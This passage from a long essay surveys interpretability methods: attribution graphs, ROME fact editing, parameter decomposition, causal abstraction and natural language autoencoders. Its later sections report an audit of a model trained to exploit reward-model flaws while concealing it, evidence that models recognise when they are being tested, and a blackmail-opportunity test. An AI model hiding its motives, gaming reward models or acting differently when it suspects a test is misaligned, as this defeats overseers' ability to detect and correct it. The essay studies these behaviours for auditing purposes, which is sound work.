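To study a single prompt, the researchers fix the attention patterns at the values they have in Haiku and add "error nodes", which supply whatever the transcoder failed to predict. The surrogate then reproduces Haiku's activations on that prompt exactly, but this is no evidence that the features are right, because the error nodes make up every difference. The setup does make influence simple to describe, since the input to each feature is now a sum of contributions from earlier features, error nodes and words. The researchers draw these contributions as a graph, remove the minor ones, and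 group features with related meanings by hand.

In the graph for the Dallas prompt, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. Features for the word "capital" activate others that promote naming a capital. Both paths lead to features that promote "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues also found evidence of a shortcut alongside the two-step route.

Since the graph describes the surrogate, the researchers tested it on Haiku itself, using labels and groups of features they had chosen beforehand. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the features for naming a capital barely changed, and Haiku named the capitals of other states. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, Haiku continued with words that were not capitals. They then analysed the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas and found a group of features for California. When they suppressed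 the Texas group and activated the California group on the Dallas prompt, Haiku answered "Sacramento".

A memorised link from Dallas to Austin gives no reason to expect that answer. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) treat this case as a model of a proper test, because the explanation made a prediction that could have failed and the original model produced the result. They add that the manipulated features still belong to the transcoder, so the test reduces the dependence on the surrogate but doesn't remove it.

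The experiment also shows more clearly that the Texas step can control the answer than how much it normally contributes. To suppress a group, the researchers set it to a negative multiple of its usual value, which goes further than switching it off. Ameisen and colleagues write that they typically tried interventions at several layers and used the layer with the largest effect. Neither choice accounts for the change to "Sacramento", but both make it hard to tell how much of the support for "Austin" came through Texas and how much through the shortcut.

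### How closely the surrogate follows the model

Without the error nodes, the surrogate is much less accurate. Ameisen and colleagues found that its most likely next token matched the original model's 50 per cent of the time at best. This figure is for a small 18-layer model, not Haiku, and covers only tokens that the model predicted correctly with less than 80 per cent confidence, which leaves out the easiest cases. *Understanding AI from the Inside* still gives about 50 per cent as the level of agreement. The reconstruction error was 21.7 per cent for Haiku's transcoder and 11.5 per cent for the small model's.

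Errors that make a model choose the wrong word may matter less in other kinds of output. *DifFRACT* (2026) replaced all 32 neuron blocks of an image generator with transcoders, without error correction, and reports that the images were qualitatively the same as the originals, though not identical.

Even when the surrogate's outputs match the original's, it may compute them differently. To check this, Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in both and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction), but the differences grew considerably over further layers. Larger transcoders matched the original's outputs more often but seemed to match its responses to changes slightly less well.

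The transcoder's design suggests one way its features could differ from the network's own computation. The penalty on a feature depends on the combined length of all the weights with which it writes. A feature that writes to one layer with weights of length 1 has a combined length of 1. Writing to a second layer with the same strength raises this to √2, or about 1.41, whereas adding a separate feature for the second layer would bring the total to 2. The penalty therefore favours early features that write directly into later layers.

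A network might compute in one layer whether a differs from b and whether c differs from d, and in the next layer whether both are true. Four input combinations give the answer "yes". A cross-layer transcoder could use one early feature for each combination and write "yes" directly into the later layer. Every output would be right, but the graph would show one step where the network takes two. Ameisen and colleagues give a milder example from a prompt about Copenhagen. Transcoders trained separately on each layer showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing each other through several layers, but the cross-layer transcoder did not show this. An intervention can confirm an intermediate step that appears in a graph, like Texas, but the absence of such a step is weak evidence that the network took a single step.

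A larger gap is that the graphs don't explain attention patterns, which the method takes as given. When Haiku answers a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traces the answer "B" to the letter B beside 1945. It doesn't show how the model picked out 1945, because that happened in the attention patterns. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extended the graphs to explain attention patterns as well. In another case, Haiku refused a prompt, written in scrambled capitals and misspellings, that asked for password-stealing software. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace where the refusal came from.

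Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They say their published cases are successes selected from a larger number of attempts, and cover only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Researchers from several laboratories have since replicated and extended the work, according to Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features and circuits.

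Some of the rest may remain unexplained because a complete account would be too large to follow. For one prompt about an acronym, stricter pruning cut the graph from 236 nodes to 55, but its score for how much of the important influence it accounted for fell from 0.87 to 0.70. Shi and colleagues describe a similar compromise with circuits of autoencoder features. The circuits the researchers interpreted were small and had a faithfulness of only 0.21, where 1 means that the circuit performs as well as the whole model.

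### Changing one fact

The swap from Texas to California affected only one run of the model. If a fact has its own place in the weights, one should also be able to change it permanently without changing the others, just as Henry lost only his belief about the car keys.

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, began by looking for that place. Their model completed "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". They added noise to the building's name so that the model failed, then restored one internal state at a time to its undamaged value to see which of them brought "Seattle" back. Neuron blocks in the middle layers, at the last token of the name, had a strong effect. Their editing method, ROME, treats a weight matrix W in such a block as a memory that turns a pattern for the subject, k, into a pattern for what the model recalls about it.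 To make the subject with pattern k* produce a new pattern v*, ROME changes the matrix so that its output for any k becomes

W′k = Wk + (v* − Wk*) · s(k), where s(k) = (k*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

and C records how such patterns usually vary together. For the edited subject, s is 1 and the output is exactly v*. With this method they could make a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome.

The formula also shows where side effects come from. If another subject's pattern has an s of 0.1, its output moves a tenth as much. The same thing happened to Hinton's gorillas when the network learned that chimpanzees like onions. The matrix C keeps the disturbance small for typical patterns, but if the patterns in a memory overlap, the disturbance can't be zero for all of them.

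*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether locating a fact helps in editing it. The tracing results gave no insight into which layer was best to edit for overwriting a fact. In one variant of the editing task they had some relation to editing success, but the choice of layer predicted success far better. Tracing and editing results can differ because restoring a state shows that information passing through it is enough to bring an answer back, whereas an edit only has to add something strong enough to override the old answer. Many layers can do this because they add to the same running total. Similarly, "Fish have eggs" could be put into eight weights of Network A, although training Network B on that sentence changed weights throughout. A successful edit is therefore poor evidence that the fact was stored where the edit was made.

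In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) point out that an edit to who someone's father is should also change a model's answers about that person's siblings. The editing methods they tested often failed to make such changes consistently, and stating the new fact in the prompt worked better. In *Model Editing at Scale Leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024) made many edits in a row with ROME and a related method. The models gradually lost earlier edits and other abilities, then deteriorated abruptly.

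More recent results are mixed. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEdit*, restrict each change to directions that have almost no effect on a large sample of patterns the editor wants to preserve. This protects the sample well, but patterns outside it have no such protection. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, found that success rates for single edits fell from 96.8 per cent in earlier reports to 38.5 per cent under realistic conditions. The earlier rates were higher mainly because those tests had fed the model the correct answer word by word as it responded. After 1,000 successive edits, the methods they tested failed badly.

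Some of this difficulty arises because facts are logically connected, whatever network stores them. Someone who believed the Eiffel Tower had moved to Rome would also change their mind about the Paris skyline, so an edit to the tower's location should change some other facts too. Whoever makes the edit has to decide which ones. When an edit alters a fact that has no logical connection to it, the side effect is clearly due to how the network stores facts.

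### Splitting the weights

ROME adds a new piece to a weight matrix without first finding out what pieces the matrix already consists of. Parameter decomposition looks for those pieces. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, recovered known mechanisms from toy networks this way. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied a stricter version to a small four-layer language model, the one whose weights they divided into 38,912 components. They write each weight matrix as a sum,

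W ≈ Σ_c u_c · v_cᵀ

in which component c reads the direction v_c and writes the direction u_c. Unlike the features of a transcoder, these components add up to the model's own weights, apart from a small remainder. Removing some of them leaves a network of the original design, so the explanation can't rely on computations that the original architecture is unable to perform.

A second network estimates which components are unimportant for a given input. Components count as unimportant only if weakening or removing them in any combination leaves the output unchanged. Removing them all at once would be an easier test, but it could miss important components. For example, if two components push the output in opposite directions and cancel out, removing both changes nothing. The stricter test counts both as important because removing either one alone changes the answer.

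The rule also excludes a kind of cheating. Someone could invent a separate component for every training text, each built to give the right output for that text and marked as important only there. This would be a lookup table that reproduces every output without describing how the network works. It would pass the weak test but should fail the strict one, because components invented for other texts would interfere when put back in.

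On average, 205 components were important per token. The table shows how well the model predicted text with different components in place. A lower loss is better, and the last column shows when the original model reached the same loss during training.

| Components in place | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All components, without the remainder | 2.72 | 82.4% |
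| Unimportant ones weakened at random | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only those with an importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only those with an importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

With only the components rated above 0, the loss rises by 0.23, so the typical probability of the correct next token falls by about a fifth. The original model had reached this level after less than an eighth of its training, and most of what it learned later is missing from the shortest descriptions. Bushnaq and colleagues compare this with a sparse autoencoder for GPT-4, which replaced just one layer and reduced the model to a level equivalent to 10 per cent of its training, though they warn that such figures are hard to compare between models.

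They also compared their components with transcoders on the same small model. For a given number of active parts, the components preserved the model's predictions better. When both methods were trained on the same objectives, that general advantage disappeared, but the components still did better on objectives not used in training.

The deliberate search for damaging combinations of unimportant components changed the output moderately after 20 steps (a divergence of 0.83 from the original predictions) and destroyed it after 320 (a divergence of 40.2). Bushnaq and colleagues don't think complete resistance to such a search is desirable, since an adversary can add up tiny amounts of interference from thousands of parts that have almost no effect in normal use. They say they don't know how much resistance is enough.

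Even a perfect score would not always settle which of Clouseau's beliefs was his reason. Suppose that a network had one component for the closed hotel and another for the cancelled train, that both were active, and that either was enough to conclude that the butler was lying. Removing both would change the conclusion, but removing only one would not. Because the method marks as few components as possible as important, it would mark just one of them. Either choice would pass the test, so the method could report one reason when there were two. The method also penalises components that are important very often, so it would favour whichever one the network needed less often elsewhere, which has nothing to do with the butler. If only the hotel component had been active, and the train component did not take over when the hotel component was removed, the test would correctly identify the belief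 about the hotel as the reason.

Bushnaq and colleagues edited the model by hand, using a component that was important when an emoticon had just begun, for instance after a colon. They changed what the component wrote so that the model would continue with "o". The edit worked, with some side effects. They compared it with a standard method that trains a small adjustment to the weights. With 10 examples, the standard method caused less disturbance than the manual edit in text around emoticons, but more in text elsewhere. With 947 examples, it did better than the manual edit in both places. They had picked the task because a few components seemed to deal only with emoticons, so the conditions favoured the manual edit. The manual edit's advantage is that somebody who read the component's label could design it without any training examples.

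### More than one explanation that passes

Clouseau's case had two answers because two parts did the same job. Whole explanations can also fit a network equally well, and the theory of causal abstraction makes it possible to count those that do. A simple algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if the network's states can be mapped to the algorithm's variables so that swapping values has the same effect in both. To test a mapping, researchers run the network on two inputs, copy the state for one variable from the second run into the first, and make the same swap in the algorithm. If the network's and the algorithm's outputs agree for every such swap, the algorithm has a perfect score.

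For example, a tiny network can compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of A and B is on. Unit 1 adds A and B, and unit 2 computes ReLU(A + B − 1). The output is unit 1 minus twice unit 2, and anything above ½ counts as true.

| Inputs that are on | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Exactly one | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 2 | 1 | 0 |

One explanation is that unit 1 stands for "at least one is on", unit 2 stands for "both are on", and the output is yes when the first statement is true and the second is false. To test it, we can run the network with both inputs on and copy in unit 2's value from a run with one input on. The output becomes 2, which counts as yes. The explanation gives the same answer, because "at least one" is still true and "both" is now false. The network and the explanation also agree on all the other swaps.

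But another explanation passes the tests just as well. The direction "unit 1 minus twice unit 2" may already hold the XOR of the inputs, with the output only copying it. The two explanations differ on whether the network computes XOR in the hidden layer or in the last step. The tests do rule out some explanations, such as the algorithm "A without B, or B without A". That algorithm requires information about which input is on, but the hidden units have the same values whether only A or only B is on.

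Méloux and colleagues counted all such explanations in a network with two hidden layers of three units each, trained on the same function. They first looked for circuits, parts of the network that still give all the right answers when the rest is removed. They found 85, and each allowed on average about 536 consistent ways of reading its units as logical operations, making more than 45,000 explanations in total. They then worked in the other direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and searching the network for places where each might be. Both algorithms fitted, in a total of 159 ways, and every one had a perfect score for swaps.

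As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of readings rose from 38 to 910,000. None of the networks had only one reading of its circuits. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number, at least up to four functions, which suggests that spare capacity causes part of the problem. Some of the circuits may also differ only by connections that hardly matter. Méloux and colleagues could not count all the circuits in larger networks, but they found 3,209 valid ones in the last few layers of a network that told handwritten 0s from 1s. Nobody knows whether a language model, which has to use its capacity for many tasks, has proportionally fewer.

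The mappings in these experiments were simple. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if a mapping can be as complicated as one likes, any algorithm fits any network under fairly mild assumptions, mainly that a layer's activations still distinguish all the inputs. A flexible enough mapping can use an activation to work out the input, run the chosen algorithm on it, and present the results as the network's variables. After a swap, it can translate the changed variables back into an activation that makes the network give the required answer. Because the mapping runs the algorithm itself, the explanation would fit equally well if the network had learned nothing. They confirmed this with language models that still had their random starting weights. These models could not work out who receives something in a sentence with two names, but the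 mapped algorithm got a perfect score.

Allowing only linear mappings would rule out mappings complex enough to run an algorithm of their own, but it assumes that the network stores its variables linearly. It would miss a network that stores them another way, such as by using a unit's positive values for one feature and its negative values for another. Sutter and colleagues conclude that causal abstraction means little without some assumption about how networks encode information, and that nobody has a principled way to balance a mapping's complexity against its accuracy.

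Méloux and colleagues considered choosing the explanation with the fewest parts, but in their experiments this did not single out one explanation, and they doubt that one extra node is a good reason to reject a different algorithm. They suggest requiring an explanation to cover all of the network's states, with experimental justification for anything left out. Another possibility is to accept several explanations, as physicists accept two formulations of classical mechanics that assume different things but predict the same results. That is reasonable if the aim is to predict outputs, but someone who wants to edit the network needs to know more, because two explanations that put the same variable in different places would lead to different edits.

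In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) recommend the shortest explanation that is detailed enough to reconstruct what each part it covers does, to within a chosen error. In the XOR network, if no error is permitted, the label "at least one is on" for unit 1 fails because it doesn't distinguish the value 1 from the value 2. "The number of inputs that are on" passes and is no harder to understand. If the permitted error is ½, both labels pass, because a guess of 1.5 is within ½ of either value.

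## Can ordinary language carry what an activation contains?

Asking a model how it reached an answer is much easier than tracing a circuit, which takes a lot of work for every prompt. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues tried asking Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model from the Dallas example, after it had correctly added 36 and 59. It described the method taught in school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. The traced graph instead showed two parallel paths. One estimated the sum's approximate size, the other worked out the last digit from the 6 and the 9, and together they gave 95.

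The model had presumably learned to add and to explain addition separately. Its training text includes many descriptions of carrying, but none of how its own features add numbers. Anyone with the same general knowledge could have given its explanation without access to the process, as with the reasons people gave for choosing stockings.

Researchers can also leave the model's account of itself aside and try to translate its activations into words.

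### From numbers to words and back

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train a pair of language models to do this. A sparse autoencoder rebuilds an activation from dictionary entries that somebody has to label afterwards. A natural language autoencoder rebuilds it from a few short paragraphs of English:

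1. The model under study reads a text, and the researchers record its activation h at one token, in a layer about two-thirds of the way through. They scale h to length 1.
2. A copy of the model, the verbalizer, receives a fixed prompt that asks for a description of a vector. The activation takes the place of one word in that prompt, and the verbalizer generates a description z.
3. Another copy, the reconstructor, has only the layers up to the one that h came from. It reads z, and a simple learned formula converts its activation at the last token into a reconstruction ĥ.
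4. Training adjusts both copies to reduce the average of ‖h − ĥ‖².

The reconstructor learns by small corrections towards the right vector. The verbalizer can't learn this way, because it outputs whole words, and "rabbit" can't be adjusted slightly towards "mouse". It learns by reinforcement instead. It generates several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes the ones with smaller reconstruction errors more likely.

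Nothing in this objective requires the text to be true, or even readable. In some early runs, the descriptions became garbled while the reconstructions improved. The researchers now prevent this in two ways. Before the reinforcement stage, they train both copies on summaries written by another Claude model, which was told to read a passage and list what a language model must be "thinking about" at the point where the passage ends. These summaries are one model's guesses about another. During the reinforcement stage, the researchers add a Kullback–Leibler penalty that grows as the verbalizer's word probabilities move away from what they were after this initial training. The fluent English therefore comes from the summaries and the penalty.

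After the warm start, the descriptions recovered about 30 to 40 per cent of the variance in the activations. Further training raised this to between 60 and 80 per cent for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6. That is a lot for a few paragraphs of text, but some of the information comes from the reconstructor. It consists of most of a language model, and it can turn the word "Texas" into thousands of numbers because it has the same origin as the model under study. A person who reads "Texas" can't produce those numbers. Like the one-page instruction for sexing chicks, the description depends on abilities its reader already has, so the score measures how well this particular reader can reconstruct the activation from it.

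### Editing the description

If a description captures something the model uses, changing the description should show how to change the model's behaviour. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this on a rhyme. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," Opus 4.6 usually ends the next line with "rabbit". The verbalizer's description at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, mentioned a rabbit several times. It also included invented details, such as a line about painting in a white jacket.

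They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", and ran both versions of the description through the reconstructor. The difference between the two reconstructions gave them a direction Δ, which they added to the real activation at the line break:

h → h + α · ‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖

With a large enough α, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit" and most often ended the line with "mouse" or "house". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reported a success rate of roughly 50 per cent, and some of the other lines were odd, such as one about "a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the activation with the edited reconstruction had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it worked on Haiku 3.5 with an autoencoder trained at the layer where earlier tracing had located rhyme planning.

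The edited text contained the word "mouse", so the added direction might just have made that word more likely. Another experiment avoids this problem. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but earlier instructions included a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of one token in the formula and added the resulting direction at that token. The model gave odd numbers much more often, and a random direction of the same kind had less effect. Neither "reward" nor "penalty" is a possible answer to the request, so the edit must have worked through what the words mean. However, the behaviour itself was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it with the public version of the model.

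They interpret the result as evidence that the description captured the model's belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld suggest a weaker reading, in which the added direction acts like a sentence in the prompt stating that even numbers are penalised. A model could respond to such a sentence whatever role the original activation played. The experiment does usefully show that the reconstructor can turn an English phrase into a direction with the corresponding effect.

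### Searching for a hidden motive

Auditors often don't know what they are looking for, so a method that describes activations without being asked a question is useful to them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested such a method on a version of Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to misbehave. Its training text included invented documents about an Oxford study of flaws in reward models, the networks that score a language model's answers during training. One flaw described in the documents was a preference for recipes with chocolate. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 such flaws and to hide that it was doing so. An AI auditor succeeded if it discovered that the model's odd habits all came from its knowledge of these flaws.

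Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that auditors without access to the training data won between 12 and 15 per cent of the time with the method and less than 3 per cent of the time without it, even with other interpretability tools. The method helped, but most audits still failed. When auditors could search the text that contained the invented documents, they did well with the search alone, and the method gave no further benefit.

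It is also unclear where the information in the successful descriptions came from. The researchers made the verbalizer from a copy of the misbehaving model, so it had been trained on the same documents. When a description named the Oxford study, the name might have come from the activation or from the verbalizer's weights. Differences between layers give some evidence that the activation mattered, because verbalizers trained on a later layer mentioned particular flaws but not reward models in general. An auditor could use the information from either source, but it shows what the activation contains only if it came from the activation.

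Researchers also use the descriptions to find out whether a model recognises that it is being tested. In a test of whether Claude would do damage while writing code, Anthropic found signs of this recognition in the descriptions 16 per cent of the time, although the model never mentioned it. The figure was 26 per cent on a well-known set of programming problems and under 1 per cent in ordinary conversations. The rate also changed as expected when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made the tests more realistic, or steered the model towards or away from recognising a test. But the method missed some clear cases. In a test that gave the model an opportunity to blackmail someone, the model sometimes wrote that it suspected a test, but this suspicion was missing from the descriptions of neighbouring tokens.

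### Identifying a state and describing what it does

Šekrst and Geld argue that a successful reconstruction shows only that the text identifies the right activation. Suppose a description states that an activation occurs with words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first part may be enough to reconstruct the activation. If so, deleting the second part would not lower the reconstruction score. Neither would replacing it with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, provided the new words left the reconstructed vector unchanged. Only the claim about softening bad news would be an explanation, but the score would be the same without it.

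They apply the same point to the Dallas example. "The state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" both refer to Texas. If a reconstructor recovered only what they have in common, the two phrases would score equally well, but only the first indicates how the model got from Dallas to Austin.

The wording can affect the reconstruction, as the edits to "rabbit" and "reward" did. Šekrst and Geld accept this but argue that the score measures where the words move the vector, not whether they are true. They cite an experiment in which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted single claims from descriptions and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims did the most harm on average, then false claims related to the text, then unrelated false claims. If the score measured truth, deleting a false claim should have the same effect whether or not it was on topic. We would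 expect the observed order if the score measured closeness to the topic. All of these claims were about the text the model had read, so the experiment didn't test any claim about what the model was doing with it.

This is a sound objection to treating the score as a guarantee, but identification alone is sometimes enough. Early versions of Opus 4.6 occasionally answered English questions in Russian. In one conversation, the descriptions of the model's activations referred to Russian long before the reply, and even before the prompt mentioned vodka, the most obvious cue. The researchers could see that this was suspicious without knowing what role the state played, and it led them to faulty training examples in which someone had translated the questions into English but left the answers in the original language.

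Recognising a test is different, because the description of the state is what matters there. A state that responds to artificial wording or the format of a benchmark would also be more common in tests than in realistic prompts. Šekrst and Geld point out that the experiments can't distinguish such a state from a belief that the model is being tested. They add that researchers can check descriptions of ordinary behaviour by other means, but have no independent record of a real model's hidden aims, which they most want to detect.

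They propose reporting the identifying and explanatory parts of a description separately, and treating the explanatory part as a hypothesis until it passes a test. The test is to edit the explanatory part and see whether the reconstruction changes. If it doesn't, the score provides no support for that part. If it does, one can steer the model with the difference between the two reconstructions and check the effect. As with the rhyme, though, this would show what adding the direction does. To find out what the original state was doing, one would also have to remove it and see whether the behaviour stops.

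### One false claim at a time

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* tests how well a reconstructor can tell a true description from a false one. For each of 40 conversations, Denamganaï (2026) compared the verbalizer's description with eight descriptions of activations from other conversations. The reconstructor placed the right description closer to the activation in all 320 comparisons. Denamganaï then compared the original description with fluent alternatives that replaced one claim with something not in the conversation. The reconstructor placed the original closer only 60.2 per cent of the time, where chance would give 50. This is about one and a half standard errors above chance (35 cases, standard error 6.7 percentage points), so the reconstructor may have done no better than chance.

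The result fits Šekrst and Geld's distinction, but Denamganaï's test relies on the assumption that the verbalizer's original description is true. If the original claim was false, the test compared two false claims, and there was no reason to expect the reconstructor to do better with either.

In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) took 1,517 specific claims from a released verbalizer for the language model Qwen2.5-7B and replaced each with a false alternative. The reconstruction of the activation became noticeably worse for only about 2 per cent of them. This is a lower bound, because the test often misses information that is present. In one check, it detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28 per cent of the time. If it were equally insensitive to specific claims, the true share would be about 7 or 8 per cent. The reconstruction survived paraphrasing but collapsed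 when Dingeto hid the content words, so the reconstruction score depended mostly on the gist of the text.

In that model, a probe also had trouble finding many of the missing details, so they may not have been in the activation at all. Dingeto therefore built stories and marketplace scenes by filling in templates, so that he knew exactly what each activation could contain. The verbalizer still failed to report some details that were there. In the marketplace scenes, a probe recovered certain details 55 to 72 per cent of the time, but the descriptions stated them correctly only 15 to 26 per cent of the time.

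All five standard training runs also developed what Dingeto calls private codes. For example, a verbalizer might write "mirror" whenever a story contained a lamp. The reconstructor would learn to interpret "mirror" as lamp, so the false word would improve the score. To detect such codes, Dingeto gave the descriptions to another reconstructor that had not been trained on this verbalizer's output. On the details affected by codes, the share of claims that the reconstruction depended on fell from 53–89 per cent to 8–23 per cent, while true claims kept their effect.

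Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little evidence of hidden codes in their own autoencoders. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French reduced the scores only slightly. These tests would catch a code that depended on word order or style, but probably not one that used "mirror" to mean lamp, because a good French translation would still mention a mirror. Training a separate reconstructor is a better test for that kind of code.

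Dingeto's solution is to change how the model under study is trained, adding small classifiers that have to recover chosen details from its activations. In the artificial scenes, new verbalizers then stated those details almost perfectly, the private codes disappeared, and the model predicted text almost as well as before. On Pythia-160M, a small pretrained language model, a probe could recover the chosen details reliably, but the descriptions stated them correctly only about 45 per cent of the time. The method also requires someone to decide in advance which details matter, whereas natural language autoencoders were meant to reveal things nobody had thought to ask about.

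### Better scores and more invention

In Fraser-Taliante and colleagues' experiments, claims about a text's broad topic were correct more often than claims about names or quotations. Claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were also more reliable. The overall rate of false claims stayed roughly constant during training. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) repeated the training on three openly available models and found that both the rate of false claims and the number of badly written passages rose as reconstruction improved.

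They also evaluated the four autoencoders Anthropic had released. One language model answered questions using only the description, and another compared each claim in the description with the original text.

| Model described | Questions about the text answered correctly | Correct continuation chosen from ten | Claims the text contradicted or did not support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.4% | 98.0% | 92.6% |
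| Gemma-3-12B | 84.7% | 96.6% | 83.1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85.7% | 98.2% | 76.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7% | 99.0% | 76.4% |

So the descriptions were very informative, although at least three-quarters of their claims had no support in the text. But the last column overstates how often they were wrong about the model. A claim about the rabbit at the line break would presumably count as unsupported because the word had not yet appeared, even though the model was about to produce it.

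One example suggests how a false claim can still be informative. The source text gave the real name of a singer, Jonn Hart, as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description correctly indicated that the text was revealing somebody's real name, but the names it gave were "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell". Two of these surnames share several letters with the right one, so they may have brought the reconstruction closer to the activation than leaving out the name would have. The reward is higher for a nearly correct name than for an accurate but vague "some surname".

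Lek and colleagues also show that the usual score can give no credit for a perfectly true statement. Suppose that an activation is equally likely to point right, left, up or down, and that a description states only that it is horizontal. This rules out half of the possibilities. But right and left cancel out, so the average of the remaining directions is zero and the reconstructor's best guess is no closer than before. In general, when guesses have length 1, the lowest expected error is

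2 − 2‖μ‖

where μ is the average of all the activations that fit the description. In this example it is 2 with or without the word "horizontal".

The alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor the description and a noisy copy of the activation, and asks it to remove the noise. Suppose the true direction is right, (1, 0), and mixing in an equal amount of random noise produces the copy (0.5, 0.5). From the copy alone, right and up are equally plausible, and the best estimate is about (0.30, 0.30), with a squared error of 0.58. Adding the description "horizontal" rules out up and down, which moves the estimate to (0.61, 0) and cuts the error to 0.15. The verbalizer therefore earns a reward for a true but partial description.

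On the three models, Flow-NLA kept much of the gain in useful information, with fewer writing defects and a smaller increase in false claims than the standard method. It does not remove the cause of confabulation, because the reward still depends on predicting the activation. Lek and colleagues acknowledge that it can still favour unsupported wording. Rewarding agreement with the source text directly would have encouraged the verbalizer to describe the text whether or not the activation contained that information.

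### Is the verbalizer only repeating the text?

An activation contains a lot of information about the preceding text, so a verbalizer could appear to read the model's thoughts when it is only reconstructing and summarising that text. Descriptions sometimes quote the text. The best evidence that they also contain information beyond it comes from models that process the same text differently.

Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, used brief fine-tuning to make three versions of each of four base models. Each version was trained to hint at a secret word ("moon", "ship" or "snow") without ever saying it. They did not retrain the verbalizers on these versions. They gave all three versions the same prompts, which contained none of the secret words. The verbalizers' descriptions named a version's own secret word at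 12 to 25 per cent of the positions in this shared text, and another version's word at no more than 2.8 per cent. A verbalizer that only restated the input would have given the same descriptions for all three versions.

Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, went further and described vectors that no text had produced. They added and subtracted activations, as in "king minus man plus woman equals queen". When the activations came from the words themselves, the descriptions named the expected word 80 to 87 per cent of the time and almost never mentioned the subtracted word. When the researchers subtracted a base model's activations from those of its fine-tuned version, the descriptions revealed most of the secret words, even at positions before the user's prompt. The descriptions were worse than the best specialised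 methods at detecting models that had become broadly harmful after training on narrow bad advice. A single hidden noun is probably easier to name than a change in character.

These experiments show that the text depends on the activation. They don't test whether the text correctly describes what the model does with the secret word, so Šekrst and Geld's objection still applies.

A description may also miss information because it is based on activations from the wrong layer. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, a verbalizer trained on layer 24 revealed six secret words more reliably when it received activations from an earlier layer. The 2026 study therefore gave a new verbalizer the activations of 28 layers at once, while the reconstructor still rebuilt only those of layer 24. The new verbalizer was more sensitive than the original to information in the early layers,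 and did about as well or better on the other tests.

### What a model is ready to say

Gurnee and colleagues (2026) approached the question from the model's side, by asking which parts of an activation make it more likely to produce particular words. Their method, the J-lens, needs no verbalizer. As Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, explain, it first measures how a small change to an activation in layer ℓ affects the final layer, at the same token and at later ones, and averages this over many texts. The result is a matrix J_ℓ. The lens then scores every token in the model's vocabulary:

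scores = W · N(J_ℓ h)

Here W is the matrix the model uses to turn its final state into predictions, and N rescales that state as the model normally does. The highest-scoring words are those that the activation, on average, prepares the model to output now or later. In effect, each word has its own direction in the layer, and the lens measures how far the activation points along it.

This defines "verbalizable" more precisely than a fluent description can, but the vocabulary is limited. The lens can return "black" without distinguishing a black hole from black coffee. Gong and colleagues extend it by having the model complete likely first words into whole phrases and scoring each phrase against the activation. Across five models, their method placed the right phrase among the top ten entries for 36.6 per cent of 2,400 prompts. When they added the right phrase to the candidates themselves,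 it reached the top ten for at least 80 per cent of prompts. The activation usually contained enough information to recognise the right phrase, but generating that phrase as a candidate was harder.

Their method also found states that did not show in the answer. A model given two puzzles, one consistent and one contradictory, answered both with "Noor is the youngest", but the readout for the contradictory puzzle included "contradiction between the statements".

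In Gurnee and colleagues' experiments, the model's answers depended mostly on a small part of the activation, the part along a few of these word directions. A natural language autoencoder could therefore, in principle, recover most of the variance in activations and still omit most of what determines the answer.

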